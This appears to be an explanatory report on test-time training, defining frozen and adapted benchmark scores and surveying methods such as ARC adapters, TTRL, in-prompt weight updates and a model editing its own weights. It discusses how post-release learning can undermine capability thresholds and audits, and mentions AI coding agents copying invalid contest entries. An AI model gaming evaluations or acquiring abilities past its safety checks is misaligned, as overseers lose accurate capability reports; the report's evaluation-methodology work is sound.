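# Comparing the scores of AI models that train during a test with frozen-model baselines and thresholds

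## Frozen scores, adapted scores and the comparisons made with them

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which developers and outside evaluators measure an AI system's performance, usually as a percentage. People use benchmark scores to rank models, to judge whether a model does as well as humans, and to decide whether it has become capable enough to need stronger safeguards. These uses developed around models that stay the same throughout a test. Some newer systems train briefly on each task before answering it, which researchers call test-time training, and this often raises their scores. One model then has two scores on the same test, one with the extra training and one without, and it is not always obvious which to use in a given comparison.

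### Weights, and what freezing them means

A language model is a neural network, a large set of simple, connected processing units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit acts on the next. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe training as a process in which an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly when the model makes a mistake on an example, so that its output improves over a very large number of examples. Using the finished model is a separate step, called inference, in which the model responds to text and its weights stay the same.

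Freezing a model means no longer adjusting its weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual life cycle as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Evaluators and customers receive the same fixed snapshot, so the test results hold until the developer ships a new version.

Chatbots are frozen, although many seem to remember their users. *Teaching AI to learn*, from the news site Transformer, explains that Claude keeps details about users in a separate database and looks them up when needed, much as it would open an attached file. Neither this nor telling the model that it did a good job changes its weights.

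### Learning in the context and learning in the weights

A frozen model can still learn something during a test from the text in its context window. The window holds the text the model can take into account at once, including the question, the instructions and any documents or worked examples. If it contains ten solved puzzles, the model may solve an eleventh that it would otherwise have failed, but it loses that ability when the window is cleared.

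Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, put the contrast formally. Take a frozen model with weights θ_0, some data D and a question Q. If the model reads D in context, it computes a temporary memory from D and predicts the answer with θ_0 unchanged. If a developer instead fine-tunes the model on D (trains it further, starting from the finished weights), the weights themselves become a function of D, and the model predicts the answer with nothing in its window. Chlon and Huang measure both routes from the same starting point, the frozen model with an empty context:

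gain = log₂ [ p(Q | D) / p_0(Q) ]

Here p_0(Q) is the probability that the frozen model assigns to the correct answer without the data, and p(Q | D) is the probability after it has taken in the data by either route. A gain of one bit means the probability has doubled.

The paper also proves that the average gain splits exactly into three terms: the information stored about the question, plus a "prior repair", minus whatever the model stores but fails to use. The prior repair is a correction to the model's general expectations about answers, such as their format, and even data unrelated to the question can supply it. So a model that scores higher after an update may have learned how to solve the task, or it may have learned mostly what an acceptable answer looks like.

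An adapted model can do worse than a frozen one that has the same data in context. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave models, mainly Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, invented facts either in context or through fine-tuning. One dataset described fictional celebrities with the name first and the description second, and the test was to give the name from the description. The model answered almost perfectly with the whole dataset in context, but its accuracy was near zero after ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning caught up only when the training data also included inferences that a model had already drawn from the dataset in context.

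The distinction between frozen and adapted runs is not sharp. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn et al., 2025) shows that running a network with some context is mathematically equivalent to running it without that context after a small change to one set of its weights. On that view, reading a prompt amounts to an unsaved weight change. For scoring, it is sensible to count a run as frozen if the system does not explicitly change the model's weights, however many worked examples the prompt contains.

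### Defining the two scores

Take a test with n items and a model with starting weights θ. Before item i, the system may run an update procedure A on some data D_i, using an amount of computation C. The model then answers item i with the weights

θ_i = A(θ, D_i, C)

The procedure could be a few steps of ordinary training or a less common method, and D_i could be worked examples, the text of the question or material that the model generates for itself. Let g_i be 1 if the answer to item i is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score S is the average of g_i over the n items.

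A frozen score is the special case in which θ_i = θ for every item. An adapted score is one for which the procedure changed the weights, either once for the whole test or afresh for each task. The adaptation gain is the difference between them, for the same starting model on the same items:

adaptation gain = S_adapted − S_frozen

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which an open model with 27 billion weights had access to those weights and to its own graded answers to practice problems in mathematics. The procedure blocked ordinary training; the model inspected its weights and wrote new values into them through a programming session. On 490 problems it had never seen, with eight answers to each, accuracy rose from 57.2% to 63.8%, an adaptation gain of 6.6 points. The original and edited models answered the same problems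 with the same random seeds, and the gain is the average of the per-problem differences, so it could not come from the edited model getting easier problems.

The edited model's 63.8% is an adapted score when measured from the original model, because the edit came from practice on the same pool of problems. If somebody released the edited weights as a new model, 63.8% would be that model's frozen score, because a single set of weights answered all 490 problems. Whether a score is frozen or adapted therefore depends on which weights are taken as the start, and is ambiguous if they aren't named.

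The 6.6 points also come from the best session. In five of the first eight sessions that included a final check on reserved problems, the model withdrew its edit and gained nothing. Another session gained 4.1 points, and an edit under an earlier protocol gained 1.1. A smaller model from the same family, with 9 billion weights, submitted an edit that cut its score from 47.5% to zero. The gain therefore depends on the particular run and procedure as much as on the model. Test conditions also matter. Fan and colleagues mark an answer wrong if the model is still thinking after 16,384 tokens (short pieces of text), and the original model sometimes repeated one sentence until it hit that limit. The edited model hit the limit less often, so some of its gain probably comes from finishing more of its answers, and the gain might well be different with a different limit.

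Even a steadier procedure does not improve every model's score equally. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (Ouyang, Cai and Hu, 2026) applied one update method to four released models and tested them on RULER, a benchmark for handling long texts. The gains were 3.9, 3.0, 4.1 and 2.9 points. They differ by only 1.2 points at most, but that is enough to reverse the order of two models that start a point apart. Adding a fixed amount to a frozen score is therefore not a reliable way to estimate the adapted one.

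The definition above also counts right answers, which much of the research on test-time training does not report. *Beyond Perplexity* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that papers often judge an update by how well the model then predicts nearby text. In its experiment, models of three sizes were given a single training step on isolated made-up facts. At every size, the models then assigned higher probability to the facts and to the correct answers, but they got none right when asked to produce the answers freely. A paper could truthfully report improved prediction from such an update even if the adaptation gain on a question-and-answer benchmark was zero.

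A model with frozen weights can still get different scores under different conditions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models which reason at length before answering do better with more computation at the time of use. Scores also depend on the prompt and the harness, the software around the model that feeds it the task, keeps its history and passes on its actions. The same report defines a capability, for humans and AI alike, as what someone or something can do "in specific conditions". Most problems with adapted scores start when people report them without those conditions.

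### Three comparisons and what they take for granted

Anyone who ranks two models by their scores assumes that both answered the same items, with similar harnesses and a similar chance to prepare. Adaptation most visibly violates the last assumption, because one model trains directly before the question and the other answers without that training.

A human baseline is the measured performance of people on the same test under stated conditions, including who they were, how long they had and what practice they got. Comparing a model with that baseline assumes that the model's conditions match theirs in the ways that matter. Neither a frozen nor an adapted model is clearly the closer match. Someone who works through twenty puzzles learns tricks from the early ones and uses them on the later ones, which a frozen model that gets each puzzle separately cannot do. But an adapted model may train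 on hundreds of generated variants of a puzzle that a person saw once.

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards or a halt. Developers usually write thresholds into their safety policies as if-then commitments, which state what they will do if a model has a given ability. The assumption is that the system tested is the one people will use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates the problem with a model M that evaluators test before release. If M keeps learning after release, users get M′, then M″, and the evaluators' report describes a model that is no longer in use. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, raises the same problem for audits required by law. An audit can establish what a model can do before release, but training during use could later add an ability, such as carrying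 out a cyberattack, that the auditors correctly found to be absent.

### A worked example

Suppose model A scores 42% frozen and 58% adapted on some benchmark, an adaptation gain of 16 points. Model B scores 50% frozen, and nobody has tried adapting it. People average 55%. The developer's safety policy requires stronger safeguards at 50%.

| Comparison | With A's frozen score (42%) | With A's adapted score (58%) |
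|---|---|---|
| Model B, 50% frozen | A trails by 8 points | A leads by 8 points |
| People, 55% | A trails by 13 points | A leads by 3 points |
| Threshold, 50% | A is 8 points below | A is 8 points above |

Every comparison gives the opposite result when model A's adapted score replaces its frozen score. With accurate figures, a press release could use the adapted score to call A better than its rival and better than people, while a safety report uses the frozen score to conclude that the same model falls short of the level of concern.

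No blanket rule, such as always quoting the frozen score, fixes this. In the ranking, 42 and 50 are both frozen scores, so they can be compared directly, and B wins. Comparing A's adapted 58 with B's frozen 50 mixes the two conditions. A buyer who plans to use adaptation would want to compare both models' adapted scores, but B's is missing. If the same procedure adds more than 8 points to B's score, B is still ahead. Gains vary between models, so the only way to find B's adapted score is to run the test.

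If the benchmark has 100 items, the 3-point lead over people could easily be luck, because the standard error on a score of 58% is about 5 points. Telling 58% from 55% with 95% confidence would take roughly 1,000 items, even if the human figure were exact. The 16-point gain is more reliable because both scores come from the same items. If the update turned 20 wrong answers right and 4 right answers wrong, the standard error of the gain would be about 4.7 points, compared with 7 if the two scores had come from separate sets of 100 items.

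Which score to compare with the threshold depends on who can run the update. If A's developer keeps the weights private and sells access only to the frozen model, 42% fairly describes what customers get. If the weights are free to download, anyone with the procedure and enough computing power can produce the version that scores 58%, and a report that gives only the 42% omits the score relevant to the risk.

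### Why the question is pressing in 2026

Until recently, evaluators could treat training during a test as a curiosity. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) covers 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 on AI systems that take part in their own improvement, and identifies test-time training as a fast-growing line of work, with 87 papers. The search deliberately favoured recent papers, so the count is weak evidence of how fast the field is growing, but it does show that the field is active.

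The change in what the methods require is probably more important. Many earlier versions needed a special architecture and a lot of compute to train from scratch, which kept them from being used with the models people rely on. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), from ByteDance and Peking University, instead updates a part that standard language models already have, after a round of extra training that takes comparatively little compute. The method of Ouyang and colleagues also works on models that have already been released. The largest gains that Fan and colleagues report came from sessions that each took a few hours on a single graphics processor.

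Commercial products have been slower to adopt training during use. In December 2025 Wilf-Townsend wrote that no AI lab had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use, although the coding company Cursor was already updating one of its specialised models several times a day. For now, the ambiguity between frozen and adapted scores is therefore greatest for research results and for models with downloadable weights, where an outsider can produce an adapted score that the developer never measured.

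## How a model's weights are updated during a test

The update procedure A in the definition above can be almost anything that changes weights, so an adapted score is hard to interpret without knowing which procedure produced it. Most procedures use the ordinary step of neural-network training. The system computes a loss L, a number that measures how far the model's output is from some target, and moves the weights θ slightly in the direction that lowers it:

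θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

The gradient ∇L is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and the learning rate η sets the size of each weight update. The answer key isn't available during a test, so the designer needs another target for computing the loss. Researchers have used the solved examples that come with a task, the model's own most common answer, and the text of the prompt. One experiment from November 2026 used real grades, but on practice problems.

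### Training on a task's own examples

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle has two to seven pairs of coloured grids, in which one hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, and the task is to apply that rule to a new grid. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) trained a model separately on each puzzle before the model answered it.

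The demonstration pairs are the only solved material in a puzzle, so the method turns them into exercises. It hides the output of one pair, (x_j, y_j), and has the model predict it with the remaining pairs in context:

d_j = ( {(x_k, y_k) : k ≠ j}, x_j, y_j )

A puzzle with four demonstrations gives four leave-one-out tasks. The system then creates more by shuffling the order of the demonstrations and by rotating, flipping and recolouring all the grids in a task in the same way, which changes the puzzle's appearance but keeps its logic. It creates up to 250 tasks and trains on them for two passes. It does not train on the answer to the real test input.

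Retraining every weight for every puzzle would be slow, so Akyürek and colleagues use low-rank adapters. An adapter is a small addition to a weight matrix that leaves the matrix itself alone. If W has d rows and k columns, the adapter consists of two thin matrices, P with d rows and r columns and Q with r rows and k columns, and the model computes with

W + s·PQ

where s is a fixed scale. Training changes only P and Q. The number r is the rank, here 128. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, W holds about 16.8 million numbers and the adapter about 1 million, a sixteenth as many. An adapter also makes resetting easy, because the system gets the original model back by removing it.

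The adapted model then solves several rotated and flipped versions of the puzzle, each with the demonstrations in two different orders, and the system turns the answers back to the original orientation. A two-stage vote keeps the three most common answers within each orientation, then the two most common overall, because ARC allows two attempts. The next puzzle starts from the original weights with a new adapter.

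Akyürek and colleagues tested the parts of the method on 80 puzzles, using the 1-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.2, which they had already fine-tuned on synthetic puzzles. Models have improved a lot since 2024, so the scores are of historical interest, but the results show which parts mattered.

| Version of the method | Puzzles solved, of 80 |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model without test-time training | 5 |
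| Full method | 29 |
| Training only on the hidden output, not the other demonstration outputs | 26 |
| One adapter shared by all puzzles | 22 |
| Training on single pairs instead of leave-one-out tasks | 18 |
| No rotations, flips or recolouring | 13 |

(The paper prints some of these figures as percentages, but it also describes a loss of 11 tasks as a 38% drop, which works only if the 29 is a count. The adapted accuracy was therefore about 36%.)

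More than half of the solved puzzles depended on the rotated and recoloured copies. The designers knew that ARC rules usually still hold after such changes and built that knowledge into the procedure, so the adapted score partly measures their understanding of the benchmark. They also chose the learning rate and the number of passes on these same 80 puzzles, which they acknowledge may have introduced some bias. Adaptation also removed the gap between the versions with 1 billion and 3 billion weights, which scored the same after the update.

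On the full public set of 400 puzzles, the score of a model with 8 billion weights rose from 18.3% to 47.1%. The adapted run also used the transformed inputs and the vote, so the 28.8-point gain can't be attributed to the update alone.

BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 mostly verbal reasoning tasks, allows a cleaner comparison. Akyürek and colleagues gave an 8-billion-weight Llama model ten solved examples of each task, with no earlier fine-tuning and no voting. The model scored 50.5% with frozen weights and the examples in context, and 57.8% after training on leave-one-out tasks made from the same examples. These are averages over five random choices of examples, with a standard error of about 0.4 points. Training on the examples one at a time reached only 51.5%, so most of the gain depended on training in the same format as the test. The gain was also uneven across tasks, and accuracy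 on evaluating Boolean expressions (combinations of true and false) fell from 85.7% to 80.4%.

The two benchmarks also differ in how much testing a "task" includes. The system uses an ARC adapter for one puzzle with one to three test inputs, whereas it uses a BIG-Bench Hard adapter for up to 240 questions before discarding it.

### Reinforcement learning without an answer key

A mathematics exam usually comes without solved examples to train on, so Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, proposed training a model on the exam questions themselves. TTRL stands for test-time reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to give the kind of answer that earned a high reward. The trainer normally needs the correct answers to compute those rewards, but TTRL uses a vote among the model's own answers instead.

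For each question the system samples 64 responses and extracts their final answers ŷ_1, …, ŷ_64. It takes the most common answer, y*, as the label and sets the reward

R(ŷ_i) = 1 if ŷ_i = y*, and 0 otherwise.

The system then adjusts the weights to raise the expected reward, using 32 of the 64 responses. When it comes back to the question later, the updated model votes again, so the labels can improve during training.

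Zuo and colleagues trained a model for 10 passes over MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and for 80 passes over the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American high-school competition. They then scored the model on the same problems. For each benchmark, they started from the original model and carried the updated weights over from one question to the next.

The gains were large on mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from Alibaba, rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same model fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. A model from the French company Mistral fell from 0.8% to 0% on AIME.

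The obvious worry is that the majority may be wrong. Suppose a wrong answer wins the vote with a share m of the samples, and the correct answer has a share c. The samples with the winning answer get 1 and should get 0, and the correct samples get 0 and should get 1. All the others are wrong and rightly get 0. The share of correct rewards is therefore

1 − m − c

Most rewards can be correct even when the vote picks the wrong answer, if the wrong answers are scattered. At the start of training on AIME, the vote found the right answer for only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. These figures imply that about 87% of rewards were correct on the questions where the vote failed. Zuo and colleagues call this a "Lucky Hit", and they found that the model's most common answer made up only 16.6% of its predictions.

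However, the 92% makes the training signal look better than it is. When the majority is wrong, every reward of 1 goes to a wrong answer, and the update makes that answer more likely, no matter how many of the zeros were correct. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular false answer then wins a larger share of the vote in each round, and proposes checking answers with an external tool to break this loop. The danger is greatest when a model makes the same mistake consistently. If 60% of samples agree on a wrong answer and 30% are right, only the remaining 10% get the correct reward. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a majority can reflect this kind of systematic bias, especially on complex problems. Scattered answers are also risky, because the winner may have only a few votes. *What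 If Consensus Lies?* (2026) warns that voting can amplify noise when the consensus is weak.

There is good evidence that TTRL does more than copy the original model's votes into its weights. After training, a model with 1.5 billion weights scored more than 20 points higher on AMC, another set of competition problems, than the original model did by majority vote. Training on one benchmark also raised scores on others, which memorising answers could not do. On MATH-500, the model's learning curve nearly matched the curve for a model trained with the true answers, so the result is close to what a developer would get by training openly on the test set.

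Some of the improvement probably has little to do with mathematics. Zuo and colleagues split MATH-500 into five levels of difficulty and trained the 1.5-billion-weight model on each separately. Before training, it solved 25.9% of the easiest problems and 36.3% of those in the middle level, which would be odd if mathematical skill were the main obstacle. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens, and accuracy was 71.2%. The model had evidently learned to give shorter responses, and it may previously have failed many easy problems by exceeding the token limit or not stating its answer properly. Chlon and Huang's term "prior repair" covers this kind of gain. Accuracy improved by 16.8 points on the hardest level, compared with 45.4 on the easiest.

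### Updating a few weights while reading

Two methods from 2026 adapt a model to a long prompt without any solved examples or votes. Both work on the transformer, the standard design for language models. Each layer of a transformer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block, which processes each token separately. The MLP block expands a token's representation into a long vector z, then multiplies z by a matrix W to return it to its normal size. During the test, both methods change only W, and only in selected layers.

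In-Place TTT, the method of Feng and colleagues, has the model read the text in chunks, with 512 to 1,024 tokens working best. The model processes each chunk with the current W, and the system then updates the matrix:

W ← W + η Σ_t v_t z_tᵀ

The sum runs over the positions t in the chunk, and the system builds the target v_t from the tokens that come next. If a later token produces a vector similar to z_t, the new W pushes the output towards v_t, which represents what followed last time. W goes back to its stored value at the end of the document.

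A model needs further training before it can use these updates well. Feng and colleagues first trained Qwen3-4B on about 35 billion more tokens, and gave a control model the same training without the updates. On RULER, the long-text benchmark, the model with updates scored 78.7% against the control's 74.3% with texts of 64,000 tokens, and 77.0% against 74.8% at 128,000. With texts of 4,000 tokens, it scored half a point lower than the control. Feng and colleagues also measured speed and memory use, and describe the overhead of the updates as negligible.

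TTT-NTP, from Ouyang and colleagues, uses a different target and makes a single change for each prompt. The target for a token is the layer's own representation of the next token, passed through a matrix learned in advance. The system reads the prompt once, collects the vectors z as the columns of a matrix X and the targets as the columns of Y, and looks for the change ΔW that minimises

‖Y − (W + ΔW)X‖² + λ‖ΔW‖²

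The first term is the error in predicting the targets, and the second penalises large changes. This is ridge regression, which has an exact solution, so the system needs no gradient steps. To save time, it uses at most 8,192 tokens of the prompt. The system adds a scaled ΔW to W while the model writes its answer, then restores the original matrix.

Scores depend heavily on the details of the calculation. When Ouyang and colleagues replaced the regression with a simple sum like the one above, Llama 3.1 8B's score on RULER fell from 55.8% to 12.6%. With the regression, it reached 59.7%. On LongBench-v2, whose questions are about real long documents, the same model rose from 25.6% to 31.2%. That test had 215 questions, so the gain is about 12 more right answers, and some of it could be due to luck.

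Ouyang and colleagues also ran In-Place TTT themselves, and their results are much less favourable than those of Feng and colleagues. These are average RULER scores for texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens:

| Model | As released | Extra training only | In-Place TTT | TTT-NTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.8% | 49.9% | 51.8% | 59.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 70.6% | 62.9% | 62.2% | 73.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 81.9% | 77.7% | 77.3% | 86.0% |
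| Qwen3-0.6B | 68.6% | 68.9% | 66.9% | 71.4% |

The extra training by itself hurt three of the four models, so the choice of frozen baseline matters. For Llama, In-Place TTT scores 1.8 points higher than the frozen model with the same extra training but 4.0 lower than the released model. TTT-NTP scores 9.8 points higher than the equally trained model and 3.9 higher than the released one. The equally trained model is the better baseline for measuring the effect of the updates, while the released model is more useful to someone deciding whether to adopt the method.

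The table doesn't show whether In-Place TTT works, because Ouyang and colleagues prepared Qwen3-4B with 2 billion tokens and Feng and colleagues used about 35 billion. The two groups also used different training text, and most of Feng and colleagues' gain was at lengths above 32,000 tokens. The difference in preparation probably explains much of the disagreement, but nobody has run the comparison that would test this.

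### A model that edits its own weights

Each session in Fan and colleagues' self-editing experiment begins with the model's graded answers to 256 practice problems. In each turn, the model may run code that reads or rewrites its weights, answer practice problems with and without the current edit, or inspect its hidden states, which are the vectors it computes for each token. It may run itself up to 20 times and run code up to 200 times, within about three hours.

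The model evaluates an edit with the same kind of paired comparison that measured the 6.6-point gain, but on practice problems. The session's software then runs one more paired comparison on 256 reserved practice problems before the model submits or withdraws the edit.

The 6.6-point accuracy gain came from adding 0.5 to one set of constants in each of the model's 48 linear-attention layers, which use less compute than standard attention and keep a running memory of the text. According to the model's output, this edit makes the memory fade faster, so that long reasoning gets stuck less often. The share of answers that ran out of tokens fell by 7.5 points, from 33.6% to 26.1%. This drop is slightly larger than the accuracy gain, so finishing more answers could account for nearly all of the gain.

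Fan and colleagues fixed the 490 test problems, the number of answers, the statistical test and its threshold before they evaluated their first edit, which gained 1.1 points. They later reused the problems to test edits from the revised sessions. The problems did not appear in any session, but the researchers already had one result from them, so the later tests were slightly less independent than the first. Reusing the problems can hardly explain a gain with a 95% interval of 5.0 to 8.1 points.

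The smaller check on practice problems predicted the final result poorly. The edits from sessions 1 and 8 each gained 2.5 points on it, with a standard error of 1.2. On the 490 unseen problems, session 1's edit gained 0.5 points and session 8's 6.6. The check allowed only 4,096 tokens per answer, a quarter of the final test's limit, which may have hidden part of the difference.

An edit stays in the weights for as long as anyone uses them and adds no computation to each answer. The edits do not build on one another, however, because every session starts from the original model. Fan and colleagues emphasise that accuracy never fell over the eight sessions, but the rise consists of three separate submissions, at 57.8%, 61.3% and 63.8%, and three unrelated results would come in rising order one time in six.

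### The procedures compared

An adapted score obtained after 80 passes over an exam's own questions is a different kind of measurement from one obtained by resetting the weights after every prompt, even if both scores improve by the same amount. Four properties of the update procedure largely determine which other scores can fairly be compared with an adapted score.

| Procedure | Information used | Feedback used | How long the change lasts | Cost |
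|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a task's examples (Akyürek and colleagues) | The task's solved demonstrations, plus transformed copies on ARC | The correct outputs of the demonstrations | One task: a single ARC puzzle, or up to 240 BIG-Bench Hard questions | About 7 minutes per ARC puzzle on one Nvidia A100 processor, including the vote |
| TTRL (Zuo and colleagues) | All the test questions, without answers | Agreement with the model's own majority answer | The whole benchmark | 64 sampled responses per question in every pass, or 5,120 per question on AIME |
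| Updates while reading (Feng and colleagues; Ouyang and colleagues) | The text of the prompt | The tokens that come next in the text, or the model's representation of them | One document or prompt | Preparation on 0.1 to 35 billion tokens, then a small update per chunk or one regression per prompt |
| Self-editing (Fan and colleagues) | Practice problems from the same pool as the test, and the model's own weights and hidden states | Right-or-wrong grades from an answer key | Until someone replaces the weights | Up to about three hours per session on one processor, then nothing extra per answer |

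## What the update may see, and what carries over between test items

Let x_i stand for everything the system is given in test item i, including the question and any worked examples, and y_i for the correct answer. Researchers agree that an update causes leakage if it uses y_i before the system answers item i, because information from the answer key has then reached the weights and the score no longer predicts how the system would do on new items. The harder cases are updates that use the questions from other test items, or the grades on other items the system has already answered. Researchers disagree about using the other items' questions.

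It helps to check whether the system would have the same information in the situation that the score is meant to predict. The worked examples that come with a task clearly meet this condition. Akyürek and colleagues train on a puzzle's demonstrations, which a frozen model gets in its context and a person sees on the page. The adapted model uses the same information in a different way. This is also true of methods that update a few weights while reading a long prompt.

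The update may also use grades on earlier items if the test is meant to represent a job with feedback. A programmer finds out whether yesterday's fix worked, and users would want a system to learn from that. But the grades leak information about the answer if the same item comes back. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a system that only remembered which answers were wrong could score 100% by its fourth attempt. Near-duplicate items cause a milder form of this problem.

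Whether an update may use the questions of other test items depends on the application. A company that wants to sort 5,000 stored complaints has all the texts and can train on them before sorting any. A chatbot usually gets one question at a time. TTRL, which trains on a whole exam's questions without their answers, is a reasonable model of sorting the complaints but a poor model of the chatbot.

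### Training on unlabelled test questions

Some benchmarks explicitly allow this kind of training. The organisers of RAFT, a text-classification benchmark, encouraged entrants to train on its unlabelled test texts (quoted in Dubey, 2024, *Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data*). Hastie and colleagues write in a standard statistics textbook that a preparatory step gives no unfair advantage if it ignores the labels. But Gururangan and colleagues criticised a rival's higher score on film reviews because the rival had trained its word representations on the test set. Moscovich and Rosset found that, for tabular data, unsupervised preparation can bias a score in either direction.

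Dubey's experiment separates two effects that this argument tends to run together. Training on any text of the right kind may make a model better at the task, and training on the test's own text may inflate the score beyond that. For each of 25 classification tasks, Dubey drew three separate sets: some labelled texts for training, a test set, and an extra set of unlabelled texts as large as the test set. Three copies of a language model then learned the task from the same labelled texts and took the same test. They differed only in what they had read beforehand:

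- The first copy had no additional reading, which gives the accuracy acc_base.
- The second had trained on the extra texts, which gives acc_extra.
- The third had trained on the test texts without their labels, which gives acc_test.

acc_extra − acc_base is the benefit of training on additional unlabelled texts, and acc_test − acc_extra is the bias from training on the test's own texts. The two older models in the main experiment, BERT and GPT-2, gained between 2.2 and 6.3 points from the additional texts, depending on the model and the amount of data. The bias ranged from −0.39 to +0.48 points with no consistent pattern. Averaged by task, it was positive for 12 tasks and negative for 13, and always smaller than one point. Dubey also trained GPT-2 on the unlabelled texts for so long that its accuracy fell, and it fell equally whether or not the texts came from the test. Mistral 7B, which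 answered from instructions without labelled training, showed no bias either.

This is good evidence that a classification score remains a sound estimate for new texts of the same kind after a few passes over unlabelled test text. It doesn't establish the same for TTRL, because Dubey did not study self-labelling or dozens of passes over the same questions. An evaluator could measure the bias directly by adapting a model on half of the questions and scoring it on the other half.

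Unbiased scores also don't guarantee a fair ranking. Suppose model B has trained on the unlabelled test texts and model A has not. B's score may correctly predict its accuracy on more texts from the same source, but some of its lead over A comes from that training. If the training helps only with texts like those in the benchmark, as Dubey points out, the lead is weak evidence that B would do better on other work.

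Dubey repeated each comparison on 20 to 100 random draws of the data. This was essential, because when he reanalysed the data with only one draw per task, as most benchmarks provide, he had a 47% chance of finding a significant bias in either direction. A single adapted run on a small training set can easily produce the same kind of false finding.

### Scoring first and training afterwards

In language modelling, the test is to predict a text, so the text is both the question and the answer. Training on a passage and then measuring how well the model predicts it would be plain leakage. Researchers working on the recurrent networks that came before transformers already had a way around this, called dynamic evaluation. The evaluator splits the text into chunks c_1, c_2, … and scores each chunk before training on it:

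loss on chunk k = −log₂ p(c_k | earlier chunks; θ_{k−1})

θ_k = θ_{k−1} − η ∇L(c_k)

The model scores each chunk before training on it, so the weights that predict chunk k have learned only from chunks 1 to k − 1. This makes the total loss a valid score. The loss in bits is the length of a compressed version of the text, and someone with the same starting weights could decompress it by decoding the first chunk, making the same update, decoding the second, and so on. If the model trained on each chunk before scoring it, the loss could fall almost to zero, but nobody could decompress the result without already having the text.

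OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest of 2026 adopted the same rule, letting an entry train on evaluation text only after it had received its score on that text. Entrants had to predict a fixed set of web text as well as possible with a model and training code that fitted into 16 megabytes, after at most ten minutes of training on eight processors. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* highlights one entry that scored each chunk of a document and then trained a low-rank adapter on it. The entry discarded the adapter at the end of each document, which is stricter than the rule requires. OpenAI accepted the entry but noted that such approaches needed careful review. Most participants used AI coding agents, and when an invalid entry got an unusually strong score, other agents sometimes copied the idea.

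The rule is less helpful for ordinary benchmarks. After a language model predicts a passage, the passage itself supplies the right answer, but a model that answers an exam question learns the right answer only if the evaluator provides it. Providing the answer changes what the test measures, and so does letting the model keep what it learned.

### Resetting or accumulating

With a reset, every update starts from the original weights, so θ_i = A(θ, D_i). If learning accumulates, each update starts from the weights the previous one produced, so θ_i = A(θ_{i−1}, D_i), and learning from one test item carries over to the next. Researchers have also trained small networks on all the ARC puzzles together, which amounts to carry-over between every pair of puzzles.

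An accumulated score depends on the length of the test. Suppose a system's chance of success rises steadily from 40% to 80% over 100 items and then stays there. It scores about 60% on a test of 100 items and about 70% on a test of 200, although the items are no easier. The average also doesn't show how good the system was at the start and at the end, which most readers would want to know.

The order of the items also affects the score. If item 3 reveals a trick that solves a dozen others, a system that gets it first will do better than one that gets it last. Likewise, an early mistake can hurt performance on later items. Wang (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, studied repeated automatic improvement of agents on a set of command-line tasks and found that gains built on one another only when the procedure included a control against losing earlier abilities.

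*Agentic-TTT* (Lu and Kankanhalli, 2026) keeps the base model's weights fixed. Each round of training produces a separate adapter, which is stored in a library with a short description. For every new question, a trained policy chooses whether to answer with the base model, load an old adapter or train a new one by one of five methods, including TTRL. Some of these choices clearly depend on earlier questions, because TTRL first needs a pool of questions from the same domain.

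On a stream of 176 questions from eight domains, starting with an empty library, accuracy rose from 25.6% to 51.0%, or about 45 more right answers. The choice of method mattered a lot. Always using SEAL, which trains on a document supplied with the question, raised accuracy by 42.7 points on questions about a passage but lowered it by 36.8 points in mathematics, and left the overall score slightly below the frozen model's.

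Lu and Kankanhalli chose questions so that most had benefited from test-time training in an earlier screening, and they limit their claim to this curated set. The standard deviation of 1.2 points comes from training the policy three times and testing each version on the same fixed sequence, so it doesn't reflect how much the score would change if the questions came in another order. Order can matter because a question that arrives before the library holds a suitable adapter can't benefit from one.

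Resetting is usually better for ranking models, because each item then measures the same thing and the frozen run is a natural comparison. Accumulation is more realistic for predicting how a system will do after three months in one company. An evaluator who lets updates accumulate needs to run the test several times with the items in different orders, and to calculate the uncertainty differently.

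### How many independent results an accumulated score contains

The usual standard error assumes that chance variation is independent across items, which fails when updates carry over from one item to the next. The system may find a useful rule early in one run and get most of the later items right, but never find it in another run, so results within a run tend to be correlated.

Suppose a test of n items consists of chains of m items, with a reset between chains, and any two results in the same chain have correlation ρ. If a single result has variance σ², the sum over one chain has variance

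mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²

The chains are independent of each other, so the average over all n items has variance

(σ²/n) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

This is the variance of an average over a smaller number of independent items, the effective sample size:

n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

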